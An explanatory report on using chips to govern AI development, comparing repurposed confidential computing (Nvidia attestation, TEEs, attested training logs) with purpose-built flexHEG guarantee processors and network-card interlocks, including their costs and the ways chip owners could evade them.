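# Repurposed confidential computing and purpose-built governance hardware for AI chips

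## What AI chips might be asked to prove, and two ways to build the proof

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic that trains and runs neural networks. Most AI chips in use are Nvidia data-center GPUs, and Google designs its own, called TPUs. Developers of the most capable models link tens of thousands or more of these chips for a single training run.

Governments that want some control over AI development have taken an interest in chips because only a handful of companies can make advanced ones, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms across a border in seconds. A rule aimed at high-end data-center AI chips could also leave nearly all other computing alone. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that these chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as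 of 2023.

Existing rules rest largely on trust. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications), and developers supply that figure themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical means of checking such figures in the EU, the US or the UK. US export controls on advanced chips also depend on knowing where a chip went after the sale and who is using it, but they provide no way to find out. Several research groups have therefore proposed using the chips themselves to provide the evidence.

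### The parties and the jobs

The *owner* possesses and operates the chips, and can therefore open the server, swap a component or attach a probe. The *verifier*, which may be a regulator, a treaty partner or an auditor, wants proof about the chips. Both depend on the *manufacturer*, which designs the chip, signs its low-level code and vouches for the keys used to authenticate the chip's reports. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the side that has to demonstrate compliance the Prover, and notes that under some agreements each state would have to be both Prover and verifier.

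A verifier might want a report of usage, most simply the amount of computation used in a training run. US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A verifier might also want to know where a chip is. O'Gara and colleagues expect that a cheap location check would let honest buyers show that they still have the chips they bought. Finally, a verifier might want to keep a chip within a limit, for example through offline licensing, in which the chip loses performance unless it receives fresh signed licenses.

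These jobs differ in how much a verifier has to see. Checking location involves only one chip, but a training run uses thousands, each holding part of the record. A verifier who adds up the parts needs to know that no chip is missing and no operation is counted twice.

### What is already on the chip

*Firmware* is low-level code that runs on the chip. The manufacturer normally signs it cryptographically, and a chip with a feature called secure boot will not run firmware without a valid signature. This check starts from the *root of trust*, a key and some initial code that the manufacturer fixes in the hardware and that everything later depends on. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes Nvidia's version, in which the root of trust uses a key fused onto each GPU to establish the GPU's identity, and secure boot then allows only firmware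 that Nvidia has signed.

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or change. *Confidential computing* is the commercial use of TEEs to protect data and models during processing, when disk and network encryption no longer helps. The user of a TEE is usually somewhere else, and so needs a way to tell a real one from a fake. *Attestation* provides this by having the hardware sign a report, with a key held inside the chip, that identifies the chip and the firmware or software it has loaded. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, the field's industry body, states that a valid report establishes the machine's state only at the time it produced the evidence, and not what it did later.

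Nvidia sells these features on three generations of data-center GPU (Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin). Its product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, advertises them for a whole rack of Rubin chips working together.

### Two routes, and the ground between them

The *repurposed route* takes features that manufacturers already sell and applies them to governance. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that TEEs, confidential computing and related cryptographic schemes already supply, or nearly supply, several of the functions governance would need from hardware. The *purpose-built route* adds hardware designed for governance, either built into new chips or fitted to existing ones. One proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), pairs an auditable "guarantee processor", which observes the accelerator and checks compliance with agreed rules, with an enclosure that protects against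 tampering.

The two routes are opposite ends of a range. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study commissioned by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, divides the possible modifications into four categories.

The lightest approach uses software and requires no change to the chip. A program on the CPUs that manage the accelerators records what they run, and a TEE attests to the program. EQTY Lab is working on a version in which hardware keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software first loaded, and a session key then signs any code or data that arrives later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures.

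A manufacturer could rewrite a chip's signed firmware so that the chip stops working unless it receives occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. The owner cannot simply replace this firmware, as it could ordinary software. But only the holder of the signing key can install it, so a regulator would need the manufacturer's help.

Retrofitting adds a guarantee processor to an existing server. The processor might sit in a spare expansion slot or replace the network card, through which the accelerator exchanges data with other servers. Outsiders can do this without the accelerator designer's help. Petrie and Aarne note that Amazon has been putting its own network cards into Nvidia's rack systems. They worry that an owner can separate an added part from the accelerator more easily than a part built into the chip.

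The most deeply integrated option is to build the governance hardware into the accelerator, for instance as a guarantee processor on the same piece of silicon. Signals that never leave a chip are hard to intercept, and because the factory makes both parts at once, smugglers cannot divert the chips before the governance part is added. This option depends most on the manufacturer, would probably take years to reach each type of accelerator, and does not help with chips already in use.

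Software and firmware belong to the repurposed route, and retrofitted and integrated hardware belong to the purpose-built one, but the boundary is not sharp. A new program on an existing network card counts as repurposing, while a replacement card designed for governance counts as purpose-built, even though it sits in the same place and may do the same job. The options can also be combined. Petrie and Aarne suggest making each renewal of a firmware license depend on auditors having seen acceptable software records, which would provide a guarantee about future use without new hardware. They also regard TEE software as a place to develop automated checks that could later move to dedicated processors, which would make the repurposed route a step toward the purpose-built one.

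### Evidence about the past and control over the future

Verification means producing evidence about what chips have done, while enforcement means preventing them from doing something later. According to Petrie and Aarne, TEE software can make a record hard to falsify but cannot stop a developer from running other software that keeps no record. A developer with 20,000 chips could run a fully logged, compliant job on 16,000 of them (the number Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model) and an unlogged job on the rest, and all the signatures would still be valid. To rule out the hidden job, the verifier would need either an account of every chip and its working hours or chips that block unlogged work.

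The physical protection a chip needs also depends on whether the goal is verification or enforcement. For verification, Petrie and Aarne consider a *tamper-evident* enclosure sufficient, meaning one that shows marks after someone has opened it, because an inspector can then discover any large-scale tampering. Such evidence does little to stop an owner who doesn't mind being caught, so enforcement requires a *tamper-responsive* enclosure, which disables the accelerator before an intruder can reach the keys or bypass the rules.

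Security researchers would call that owner an *overt adversary*, one who breaks the rules openly. A *covert adversary* cheats only if it can avoid detection. Petrie and Aarne's example of covert cheating by a company is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests they should have failed. A covert state could assign hundreds of specialists, and might help design the governance hardware in order to plant a subtle flaw. An overt state could assign thousands of experts and apply any method they found across its whole fleet. Stealing a model may require compromising only one device, while escaping a licensing scheme may require modifying thousands or millions of chips one by one.

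### Three governance settings

Under *domestic regulation*, the owner is a company within reach of courts, inspectors and whistleblowers. Petrie and Aarne treat the company as a covert adversary, and expect it to limit any tampering to a few trusted employees and to few enough chips to report as lost. Sometimes the regulator does not have to deal with the developer's hardware at all, because a cloud provider that both sides trust can check how its customers use the chips.

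*Export control* concerns chips that leave the jurisdiction. A government allows their sale on the condition that they stay with certain buyers or out of certain countries, but has little power to inspect them afterwards. An honest buyer may welcome a way to prove that its chips have not moved. A smuggler will hide the diversion for as long as future supply depends on a clean reputation. Once the chips are in a country that the exporting government cannot reach, however, the new owner has much less to lose from detection, and the government's problem becomes close to that of dealing with an overt adversary.

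In *treaty verification*, states check each other. Petrie and Aarne assume that the cheating state acts covertly, because a state that openly broke the treaty would leave nothing to verify. They consider overt adversaries when the treaty partners also want the hardware to enforce the treaty's terms. The verifying state may trust the manufacturer no more than it trusts the owner, particularly if the manufacturer is the other side's national champion. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as that military and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that the treaty nonetheless covers.

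### Who the protection is for

Chip makers and cloud companies developed confidential computing for customers who run sensitive work on somebody else's machine. Nvidia promised these customers on its developer blog that the TEE blocks access by the cloud provider and by anyone with physical access to the servers. The draft *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), from the US research organisation MITRE, lists the system operator as the first adversary, followed by a neighbouring tenant on the same machine. AI developers are now such customers too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes OpenAI's work with Microsoft, and Anthropic's with Amazon, to bring confidential computing to the everyday running of their models.

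In that arrangement the customer wants the protection to work. It picks the software, asks for the attestation report and can switch providers if the report looks wrong. Governance often involves no such separate customer. A developer that trains models in its own data center is both customer and operator, and Google, which trains on its own TPUs, also designs the chip. The secrets in the TEE then belong to the owner, and the verifier needs assurance that a statement about them is true. Although an honest owner benefits from a credible statement, a dishonest one could use its physical control of the machine to try to falsify it.

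Physical access is one example of the mismatch. Despite Nvidia's promise, the Confidential Computing Consortium says the technology covers simple physical attacks, such as plugging a malicious device into a port, but not sophisticated ones that need long or invasive access to the hardware. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, goes further, warning that the technology is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted attack. Commercial users accept this because the cloud provider keeps the hardware in locked rooms and has a reputation to lose. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes that customers have to trust the provider to guard the hardware, and *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) adds that an attestation report does not identify the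 provider hosting the machine. A domestic regulator may also be able to rely on a cloud company's physical security, but a treaty partner would be checking a party that itself controls access to the hardware.

Security against the owner is therefore the first criterion for comparing the routes. Petrie and Aarne require only that circumvention not be worthwhile for most actors. Speed of deployment also matters, because cheaters could use other chips if most of the relevant ones lacked the mechanism. Industry willingness matters because manufacturers control the designs and signing keys, and developers would bear much of the expense. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne put the tolerable cost increase at 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% where regulation requires it and 20% with high-level backing. Political acceptability depends on whether governments, including those with no chip industry,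 would allow hardware in their data centers that might report on their work or shut it down.

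## How commercial chip attestation works and what it can report

Nvidia's confidential computing works as a sequence of checks, each relying on the one before. A verifier has to trust someone at every step, including parties other than the chip's manufacturer.

### From the factory key to a checked report

Attestation begins with a key that Nvidia fuses into each GPU at manufacture. According to *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a July 2026 post on Nvidia's developer blog, no software, firmware or host machine ever gets access to that key. The fused key certifies further keys, which sign the chip's reports. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) notes that a signature from an unknown key shows only that some key signed. Nvidia therefore issues certificates that tie each chip's keys to the company, and publishes them through a web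 service called Device Identity Services. The verifier has to trust that Nvidia and its factories kept no copies of the keys and certified only genuine chips.

Once secure boot has admitted the signed firmware, the hardware blocks any change to it until the next reset, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain. The chip also *measures* what it loads. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of code that changes if anyone alters a single bit. At each stage of a measured boot, the chip combines the fingerprint of the next component with the value already in a protected register:

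new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

Software can add to this register but cannot overwrite it, so the final value matches the expected one only if the expected components loaded in the expected order. The verifier again depends on Nvidia to write firmware without exploitable flaws and to guard the key that signs it.

A GPU gets its programs and data from a CPU, so a malicious CPU could feed it anything. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs therefore need a partner CPU with its own TEE, which according to Nertney and Mandakolathur is either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Either one creates a *confidential virtual machine*, a complete software environment whose memory the CPU encrypts. The hypervisor, the program that divides a server among virtual machines, still allocates memory and devices but can read the memory only in encrypted form. The CPU measures the virtual machine as it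 starts, so the verifier must also trust Intel or AMD. Nvidia makes the CPUs in its newest racks, so there the verifier has fewer companies to trust but depends more on Nvidia.

Next, the Nvidia driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU establish a secret key through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which keeps the key secret even if an eavesdropper records every message. They then encrypt all data that passes between them. The data usually goes through a "bounce buffer", an area of unprotected memory where the sender writes encrypted data for the receiver to read. Each message carries a tag that exposes tampering, and both sides count messages so that replaying a recorded one fails. Blackwell GPUs can skip the buffer and encrypt directly on the link if the CPU and any switch in between support the same standards. In confidential mode, the GPU also closes its debugging port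 and gives the server's management controller only basic health information.

This step relies on the driver and the other software in the virtual machine. When attestation is used for governance, the chips' owner would choose that software, so the verifier would have to inspect it.

Finally, the GPU signs its report, and software bundles the report with the CPU's measurements. Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service checks the bundle against a *reference integrity manifest*, a list of the values expected from good firmware. A careful verifier also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the signed report, so that the owner cannot reuse an old one. A verifier that does not want to depend on Nvidia's online service can fetch the certificates and check the signatures itself, but it would still need Nvidia's reference values to interpret the fingerprints.

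Gloria Z considers the biggest problem with using TEEs for governance to be hardware auditability, meaning an outsider's ability to confirm that the chip works as its maker claims. The checks above all depend on Nvidia's certificates, so none of them would reassure a rival government that distrusts Nvidia.

### What the report leaves out

An attestation report identifies the chips, their mode, their firmware and the virtual machine at launch. Nvidia says the check typically happens once, at start-up, so later activity is not reported unless the software keeps its own record. The report does not include a count of the operations performed, and Nvidia disables the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode. Verifying the chip's location would require a separate check.

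A fingerprint also means little until somebody has read the code behind it. A company running its own program on a rented server knows what the program does and only needs to know that it is running unaltered. A person using somebody else's online service learns much less from the same kind of report, because the unaltered code might be written to store everything the person types. Gloria Z draws this distinction for users of private AI services, but an auditor examining an AI developer has the same difficulty. The auditor needs the source code, enough time to study it, and a way to confirm that it produces the measured program. Developers would want to provide this without revealing proprietary techniques.

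Data can also leave the protected area. In one of Gloria Z's examples, a user runs an AI assistant inside an Amazon enclave, and the assistant sends its prompts to Anthropic's servers outside. The attestation is valid and the enclave works as designed, but Anthropic can read the prompts. An auditor would have to trace where an attested program sends its data, including any half-trained model it passes to an unlogged machine.

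### The job it was designed for

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how to use this technology to run a finished model (*inference*) without exposing the model or its users' data. The model owner wants to keep its weights and architecture secret, the user wants to keep prompts and answers secret, and the service provider wants to host the work while assuring both that it cannot see this information. The weights and prompts must be readable during the computation, because methods for calculating on encrypted data are still too slow for large models.

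To protect the weights, the model owner encrypts them and stores the decryption key with a key management service. A confidential virtual machine starts with the approved inference software and sends its attestation report to that service. If the measurements in the report match the owner's policy, the service releases the key. The CPU's TEE decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them in its private memory. The paper also describes a simpler arrangement in which only the accelerator can obtain the key. The CPU then needs no TEE, because it only passes along encrypted data that it cannot read.

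For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic refer to the two highest security levels in a RAND report on protecting weights, which cover theft attempts by state-sponsored groups and the most capable nation-states. At these levels, the TEE must resist physical attack, the encryption key must be created inside the TEE and stay there, and the code must be specified in advance, audited and signed. The developer may even want to deny its own staff access to the weights from the start of pretraining.

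Governance could reuse much of this. An auditor checking an AI service would verify the attestation and compare the software with a version open to inspection, roughly as a privacy-conscious user's app already does. Gloria Z argues that companies will therefore solve many of the verification problems for commercial reasons. Apple's Private Cloud Compute is one such service, and NVIDIA is supplying confidential computing for its expansion onto Google Cloud.

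The same protection can also reduce oversight. On 21 October 2026 Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, in which an AI developer rents whole servers and manages the software on them itself. According to Nvidia's product page, this keeps the infrastructure provider "outside the trusted boundary". That helps keep the weights secret, but a regulator would learn less from the cloud provider about how customers use the chips, and would need the developer's own attested records instead.

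### From one GPU to a rack, and beyond

Confidential computing could not be extended from CPUs to GPUs until 2023, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1). At first it covered only one GPU at a time, which is of little use for training a large model. Petrie and Aarne in 2025, and Ansari in April 2026, wrote that support for work across several GPUs or servers was missing. Support now exists for GPUs within one server and, more recently, within one rack.

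Hopper's Protected PCIe mode is a partial solution. It places all eight GPUs of a server, and the four switches that connect them, in a single confidential virtual machine, and NVIDIA has extended attestation to the switches. The mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not traffic among the GPUs over NVIDIA's NVLink connections, so anyone who can tap those connections can read it.

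Blackwell adds encryption hardware for NVLink, but software support came later. Nertney and Mandakolathur's August 2025 white paper describes eight Blackwell GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, but Nvidia's release notes from that month still listed one GPU per machine for the B200. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user who could not get the NVLink connections to appear was told that support would come in a later release. A later post confirms working eight-GPU systems. By July 2026, Nvidia's developer blog listed encrypted eight-GPU operation for both the B200 and the B300.

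NVIDIA then added support for whole racks. The Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them in one security domain, and NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. NVIDIA (2026) announced on 31 May that Vera Rubin systems were moving into full production. In October the company extended confidential computing to the previous generation's rack, the Grace Blackwell NVL72, and to eight-GPU Rubin servers, according to the Sina news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It is unclear from the report whether the older rack also forms a single domain of 72 GPUs.

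Protection for jobs that span several racks is less settled. The programme of an industry conference, CC Summit (2026), lists a June talk by Nvidia on attesting a whole Vera Rubin rack and on the company's "multi-node solution" for confidential computing, but the abstract doesn't explain how the solution works. The multi-rack case matters most for training frontier models. A job the size of Meta's 16,000-GPU Llama 3 run would fill 2,000 eight-GPU servers or 223 racks of 72 GPUs. The chips in such a job exchange results continually, so every server has to verify that the machines it exchanges data with are attested too. Software inside each TEE can check this and encrypt the traffic, but somebody has to build that software and the auditor has to review it. Ansari's and Petrie and Aarne's point therefore holds in a narrower form, since Nvidia sells protection up to the rack and has announced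 a solution for larger jobs but not publicly specified it.

Support for confidential computing varies among other accelerators. Gloria Z notes that Google and Apple both mention enclave support for GPUs or TPUs in the designs of their private AI services. A company can also attach an accelerator with no confidential features to a CPU's TEE, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call bridging. An accelerator attached this way may have no signing key of its own, in which case the verifier has to rely on the CPU, and on whoever built the server, for any claim about it. These differences matter to a developer that uses several kinds of chip. According to elsiejang1, a model's weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data center in use. An attested record would also be missing any work done on a chip that could not sign.

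### What the protected mode costs

Nvidia has published measurements for one configuration, comparing a virtual machine with confidential computing switched on to the same machine with it switched off. Nvidia ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight language model with 397 billion parameters, in 8-bit precision on an HGX B300 server with an Intel TDX processor and the SGLang inference software. Each request had either 1,024 or 8,192 tokens (word fragments) of input and produced 1,024 tokens of output.

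| Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost, 1,024 tokens in | Throughput lost, 8,192 tokens in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Nvidia advertises "up to" 98% of normal performance. Only two of the fourteen results show a loss of 2% or less, and the average loss is about 4.9% for short inputs and 2.8% for long ones. Much of the loss comes from a fixed delay each time the CPU sends the GPU a piece of work, so the loss is greatest when the pieces are small. Encrypted transfers between CPU and GPU are also slower. Nvidia's engineers had already adapted the inference software to reduce both effects, so an operator with older software might lose more.

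These are the vendor's own figures. The post's table omits the promised results for how long users wait for the first token. Since both sides of the comparison ran in a virtual machine, the figures also exclude any overhead from the virtual machine itself. Most importantly for governance, the test covers only inference on a single server. Training involves larger pieces of work, which should reduce the launch delay, but it also involves far more traffic between chips, and on a large run much of that traffic leaves the server. NVIDIA claims "near-unencrypted performance" for Vera Rubin racks but gives no figure.

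A 7.5% loss of throughput raises the cost of each token by about 8%, and a 1% loss raises it by about 1%. Petrie and Aarne guess that the industry would tolerate an overhead of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances and 5% under regulation, so the low end of this range would be tolerable in both cases and the high end in neither. But a developer that already runs in confidential mode to protect its weights has accepted this cost, so governance would add only the cost of keeping and checking records.

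### Building a claim about a training run

A claim about training needs a second signature that covers what happened after start-up, which is the job of the session key in EQTY Lab's approach. A reconstruction of how such a scheme would run looks like this:

1. The confidential virtual machine starts with a logging program that the auditor has reviewed. The program creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the TEE.
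2. The CPU and GPU sign their reports, which cover the loaded software, and the session's public key goes into the signed material. Anyone who trusts the hardware keys can now trust that this session key belongs to that logging program.
3. Before training code, a dataset or a set of starting weights enters the machine, the logging program computes its fingerprint and signs it with the session key. It does the same for the finished weights on the way out.
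4. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so the owner cannot quietly remove one from the middle.
5. The auditor follows the signatures from Nvidia's and the CPU maker's certificates to the session key, and from there to each entry. It then compares the fingerprints with the code, data and model that the developer has disclosed.

A verified log can support specific claims about how much compute a training run used. Suppose it shows that a 70-billion-parameter model was trained on one pass through 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. The auditor can calculate this total from the logged parameter and token counts, which are tied to a particular set of weights, instead of relying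 on the developer's figure.

Mithril Security, a French company, applied a similar idea in AICert, an open-source tool that ties a model's weights to the code and data that produced them. AICert gets its signatures from a *trusted platform module*, a security component that records what a computer loads as it starts. Cloud providers often supply a virtual version of this component. Anyone relying on the signatures must then also trust the provider, because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe, the provider has to guarantee that the signing key has not leaked and that the measurements are correct.

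One practical difficulty is that the logging program has to control every path by which code and data reach the GPU, or the developer can feed in material that the log omits. Another is that long training runs stop and restart. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the encryption keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. A session key held only in that machine's memory would also be lost, so each restart would need a new attestation and a new session key. The auditor would then have to match the weights saved at the end of one session with those loaded at the start of the next, and combine 2,000 sets of records for a run on 2,000 servers.

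Fingerprints help the developer by hiding the data they represent, but an auditor cannot use them to tell whether a dataset contains, for example, prohibited biological sequences. To check this, either the developer must disclose the data or the auditor's own program must run next to it in a TEE and release only its finding. Gloria Z mentions several proposals of this type, including attested evaluations of models and attested recomputation, in which a verifier repeats part of the work to see whether the result matches.

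### Work that never enters the log

An owner can avoid all of this by leaving confidential mode off. The operator has to enable the mode before the virtual machine starts, and an Nvidia GPU works normally without it. The logging program is also the owner's choice, so an unlogged job could run on the same GPUs a week after the logged one.

This is not a problem for commercial users, because they have something to withhold. If the attestation fails, the model owner does not release the decryption key and the user's app does not send the prompt. A verifier could use the same leverage where it, or a party it trusts, controls something the chip owner needs. For example, a developer that licenses its weights to a foreign data center can arrange for them to be decrypted only under approved software. But a developer training a new model on its own chips with its own data needs no secret from anyone,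 so the regulator has nothing to withhold.

The owner can also cut off the reporting. Nertney and Mandakolathur list denial of service as outside the threats that confidential computing addresses, since whoever runs the machine can always disconnect its power or network. This causes an outage for a cloud customer, but it also makes missing reports hard for a verifier to interpret, because the GPU could be in storage, broken, or running an undeclared job.

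Chip identities help to some extent. Because each GPU has its own key, an owner cannot count one chip as two in reports collected at the same moment, and a verifier with a list of every chip sold to that owner could ask about any that never reported. The CC Summit abstract also mentions "out-of-band" attestation, which usually means collecting reports through a server's management system instead of through the software doing the work. If Nvidia offered this for GPUs outside confidential mode, a verifier could confirm that a chip was present and running genuine firmware, though it would not learn what the chip was computing.

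## How flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would work

A basic weakness of attested logs is that the owner decides whether to keep them. Under the flexHEG proposal, an accelerator's data would have to pass through a separate processor, and a tamper-protected enclosure would stop the owner from bypassing it. The owner would still choose what to run, but the processor would observe it.

### From the 2024 memo to the 2025 reports

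The concept comes from David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He originally imagined a chip that would enforce an internationally agreed set of rules by itself, with no software bugs and no way to tamper with it. Since the chip would not have to report to anyone, no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was.

The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* requires that nobody be able to bypass the checks without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. It divides the design into four layers: a processor that determines compliance, the inputs it needs (such as the accelerator's instructions, a trusted clock and messages from other devices), tamper detection that can disable the chip, and a power source that keeps the protections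 running while the device is unplugged.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed a specific design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report from the same month. They described the design as an improved and extended form of confidential computing. They were confident that some variant would work, but not that it could be made secure enough without hurting the chip's price and performance. ARIA commissioned three fuller reports, all dated April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview, a report by Petrie and Aarne covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers the uses between states.

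The 2025 reports are less ambitious than the original idea. In the overview, Petrie and colleagues conclude that early devices probably could not check every rule automatically, and that nobody could justify fully trusting a technology before it had been widely used. They expect occasional physical inspections, which require a register of the chips' owners and locations. They also make enforcement optional, so a device might only produce evidence for its owner to share.

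Dalrymple co-wrote the overview but set a stricter standard in a talk two months earlier, *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025). Under this standard, a flexHEG must never become a tool for covert surveillance, whatever firmware it later receives, and its core functions must work on a machine with no outgoing connection. The overview's looser version is close to existing confidential computing, with better physical protection and a processor that outsiders can inspect, but the strict version has no close commercial equivalent.

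### The guarantee processor

The guarantee processor has to observe what the accelerator is doing, run the checks the current rules require, and sign the result. It also needs a reliable clock for rules that involve dates or durations, a secure source of random numbers, and cryptographic hardware that does not leak keys through its timing or power use. If the parties want enforcement as well as evidence, it must also be able to block the accelerator.

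Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be fast enough to repeat the work of one streaming multiprocessor, the basic computing unit of an Nvidia GPU. A Blackwell chip has 192 of these, so the processor would need about 0.5% of the GPU's computing power, although they think a slower one might be enough.

A whole GPU is very hard to audit because it is large, complicated and optimised for speed, and its manufacturer keeps the design secret. The guarantee processor has a much narrower job, so it can be smaller, simpler and slower. Its designers could also publish everything about it without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest starting from existing open-source security processors such as OpenTitan, and estimate that a suitable design would take 10–40 person-years.

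Publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it, so auditors could pick finished chips at random, scan them physically and compare them with the published design. The checks could also run on an FPGA, a chip made of uniform logic blocks that the user configures after manufacture. Hidden additions may be easier to spot in such a regular structure. The user can also load any of several equivalent configurations, so a saboteur in the factory cannot easily predict what each block will do. Unlike Nvidia's attestation, neither approach relies on certificates from the accelerator's manufacturer.

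The interim report by Petrie and colleagues favours putting the processor on a separate chip, because outsiders can audit it more easily and the same design can serve many accelerators. The drawback is that accelerators could be diverted before the two chips are assembled together. A manufacturer could remove this risk by pairing the chips cryptographically, so that the accelerator does not work without the other chip.

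The alternative is to reprogram processors that accelerators already contain. Nvidia reportedly puts 10–40 small general-purpose cores on each GPU, and some of them serve as a system processor with access to everything on the chip, including its memory. These cores are well placed to observe a workload and hard to tamper with. But they are part of a proprietary chip, so a verifier who distrusts Nvidia gains little from them.

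### The interlock, step by step

Petrie and Aarne call a component that sits on the accelerator's data path an *interlock*. In the full design it is the only way for data and instructions to get in or out, and the guarantee processor either forms part of it or can read its buffer. A verifier then doesn't need to understand or trust the accelerator's internals, which also makes it easier to adapt the design to new chips. A job that runs on many accelerators would go roughly as follows:

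1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which, using each device's unique ID.
2. Each guarantee processor reads off the list of devices it will send to and looks up their public keys. It can use a locally stored table or ask an outside governance system, which may refuse or may limit bandwidth or time.
3. Each guarantee processor generates a random session key for its outgoing data. It encrypts a copy of this key for every approved recipient and sends out the copies.
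4. The recipients decrypt the key, check if necessary that the sender is also approved, and use it to decrypt and authenticate the sender's data.
5. While the job runs, the guarantee processors record what passes through them and check it against the current rules. If the devices are set up for enforcement, they can refuse to pass on data that would break a rule.
6. The guarantee processors combine their records and sign a statement of the result.

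The first four steps form an encrypted cluster whose membership the guarantee processors have verified. Membership matters because a single accelerator in a training run appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, and only the flow of data between accelerators shows what the run as a whole is producing. If the devices must request keys from an outside system, the governance authority learns the layout of every cluster before work begins. Local tables keep the layout private, but somebody has to compile them. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table so that others can compare them.

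Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, since accelerators often send the same data to many others. But an attacker who breaks into one recipient obtains the session key of every device that sends to it, and can read or forge those devices' messages. Senders can make forgery harder by occasionally signing a fingerprint of their past traffic with their private keys. Some network switches also do arithmetic on the data they carry, such as adding up results from several GPUs. These switches would have to become flexHEG devices themselves, because they would need to decrypt the data first.

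The last two steps are meant to protect the developer's secrets. In the overview, Petrie and colleagues describe the records as "receipts" that the devices can merge and simplify. For example, three devices might each record how many operations they contributed to an intermediate result. A merged receipt gives the total, and a simplified one states only that the total is below an agreed limit. The verifier receives the simplified receipt and can check its signature.

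Some claims are too vague for a machine to derive from the receipts. In such cases, an inspector could study the detailed records in a controlled room, under the developer's supervision, and leave with only what they remember. An AI system might eventually replace the inspector and report only its conclusion.

### Why the network card is the leading candidate

An interlock could be part of the accelerator chip, a small chip beside it, part of its memory, or a separate relay on the network. The closer it sits to the accelerator's computing units, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate the work of encrypting and authenticating that data at about 75 operations per byte, and compare it with the 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations per second that Nvidia's H100 can perform:

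share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>)

| Traffic the interlock encrypts | Data rate on an H100 | Equivalent share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | about 3,000 GB/s | about 11% |
| Between GPUs over NVLink | 900 GB/s | about 3% |
| Over PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 GB/s | about 0.5% |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated circuits would probably be more efficient. They still show why Petrie and Aarne prefer the network card, or network interface controller (NIC). A current Nvidia NIC handles up to 800 gigabits per second, or 100 GB/s, and already contains encryption hardware and programmable processors. A NIC can also read the accelerator's memory directly. Amazon uses its own cards, called Nitro, as a security boundary between customers, so the industry has some experience using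 network cards for security.

The main limitation is that a NIC handles only the traffic that goes through it. In Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell rack, the GPUs exchange data with each other over NVLink, and only traffic to other racks crosses the NICs. The NICs might therefore record little of a job that fits inside one rack. The designers would also have to cover a second network, with its own switches, that connects the rack to the internet and to storage. One solution is to enclose a whole rack and treat it as a single device, since the design allows several accelerators per enclosure.

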